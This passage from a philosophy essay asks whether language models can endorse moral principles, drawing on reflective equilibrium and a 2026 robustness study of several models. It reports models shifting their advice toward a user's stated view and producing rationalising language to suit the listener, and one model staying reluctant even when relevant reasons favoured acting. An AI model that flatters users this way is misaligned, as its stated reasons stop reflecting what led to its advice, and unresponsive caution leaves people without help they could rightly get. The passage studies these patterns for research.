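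The program's advice also affects people who took no part in producing it. A patient with a 20% chance of survival who loses a ventilator to someone else may ask why. Telling her that 107 out of 109 people would have saved the greater number gives her no reason to think they were right. The argument from the veil of ignorance might do better, because she could accept that she would have had reason to want this policy before she knew how ill she would be. The bioethicist John Harris, who thinks surveys should play no part in setting such policies, agrees with Savulescu that a solution to a moral dilemma needs morally persuasive reasons. Here those reasons come from the theory, and the survey mostly shows how many people would already be willing to listen to them.

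Persuading her would not prove the principle right either. Kauppinen and Hirvelä point out that Galileo was justified in believing there are mountains on the moon, even though he couldn't convince a colleague who refused to look through the telescope. A cult leader may convince all his followers without any of them being justified. Reflective equilibrium requires acceptance, but it must come from someone who has considered the alternatives.

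In his later work, Rawls described full reflective equilibrium, in which all citizens affirm the same conception of justice, each having reached it from their own moral or religious outlook. An induced rule could be a candidate for this sort of acceptance, but agreement among five ethicists or a majority in a survey falls far short of it.

### Whether a language model can endorse a principle

GenEth clearly has no attitude to its principle, but it is less clear whether language models have attitudes to theirs. A model can state a principle, defend it, apply it to a new case and raise objections to it. Some developers also train models on the reasons for their principles. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. Anthropic explained in *Claude's new constitution* that the constitution replaces a list of standalone principles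 with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

Reasons matter for endorsement because a person who accepts a principle for a reason can tell when that reason no longer applies. A model that has learned only "respect a patient's refusal" might apply it to a delirious patient. If the model has also learned that refusals matter because people should be able to live by their own values, it has a basis for treating the delirious patient differently.

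One could say that a model endorses a principle if it applies the principle in new cases, withdraws verdicts that conflict with it, and revises it in response to relevant considerations but not to flattery or the order of the arguments. This functional view has the advantage of being testable.

*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, June 2026) reports experiments that bear on part of this pattern. It defines a model as morally robust if its moral reasoning stays sound over time and across contexts. The experiments tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, all of which now have more capable successors. Of the 200 dilemmas used, half were everyday human ones and half were ones an AI agent might face. Each came with one reason for a proposed action and one against it.

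A simulated user described the dilemma and asked for advice. Tennant and colleagues generated 48,000 conversations by varying which reason came first, whether the two reasons came in one message or separately, whether the user expressed a view, and whether the user added anything else. Another language model rated the final advice from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it), and its ratings exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time. Tennant and colleagues checked whether the advice changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same, without trying to decide which advice was correct.

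| Change to the conversation | Effect on the final advice |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant remark, for example about the weather | No effect in any model |
| A relevant new consideration | Average shifts of up to 0.66 in everyday dilemmas |
| The user states a view | Average shifts of 0.04 to 0.13 towards the user in the GPT and Gemini models, and no significant shift in Claude |
| The two reasons come in the opposite order | Advice reversed in 13–22% of cases |
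| The reasons come separately instead of together | Advice reversed in 10–24% of cases |

None of the four models met all the criteria. When the reasons came in separate messages, the later one tended to have more influence.

This is evidence against the idea that these models had stable moral views of their own, but it isn't decisive, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that professional philosophers also change their verdicts when the order of cases changes. If any sensitivity to order ruled out endorsement, hardly anybody would endorse anything. On the functional view, endorsement is probably a matter of degree, and the models had less of it than their fluent explanations suggest.

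The effect of the user's view is more worrying, even though the average shift was only 2% to 6.5% of the scale. Tennant and colleagues also found that language rationalising what the user wanted to do was more common when the user had stated a view, and most common in the very next reply. The models whose advice moved most towards the user also used more of this language. If a model's stated reasons change to suit the listener, they are poor evidence of what led to its advice.

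Claude's results illustrate a different problem. It was not significantly swayed by the user's view, but in the dilemmas about AI agents it also barely moved when a relevant new consideration favoured the action, by about 0.15 on average, although it did respond to considerations against acting. Perhaps it was applying a principle of caution that the new considerations weren't strong enough to override, or perhaps training had made it reluctant in a way that reasons could hardly affect. Its stability is a sign of endorsement only in the first case. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to ask the model for its principle and check whether that principle explains which considerations moved it.

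Even a model that passed every such test would not convince everyone. On a more demanding view, endorsing a principle means taking the reasons for it to be good ones, from a point of view of one's own, and a model might show the right pattern of behaviour without doing this. A defender of the functional view would reply that taking something to be a good reason consists in being disposed to think and act on it in the right ways. Experiments like these can't settle the dispute, because both sides could accept every result.

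If developers train a model to agree with a document, its acceptance gives them very little reason to think the principles are right, because the same training would probably have made it agree with a worse document too.

A model's acceptance of a principle may be genuine even if it comes from training. People get their values from somewhere too. Kauppinen and Hirvelä mention Aristotle's view that only someone with a good upbringing has the right starting points for studying ethics. We normally accept that a woman can endorse honesty even if her parents taught it to her, but we expect that she could come to question what they taught her if she met a good enough objection. Researchers could test for something similar in language models by training two copies of a model on conflicting principles, giving both the same arguments, and checking whether either copy changed its position in response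 to the better ones. If each kept defending the principles it had been trained on, it would be hard to describe its agreement as the result of reflection.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should generally put safety first when aims conflict, even if it has reflected carefully and concluded that this priority is wrong. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values, so Claude's reflection could also go wrong. This is a sensible precaution, but it departs from reflective equilibrium, in which a principle has no force until the person deliberating accepts it.
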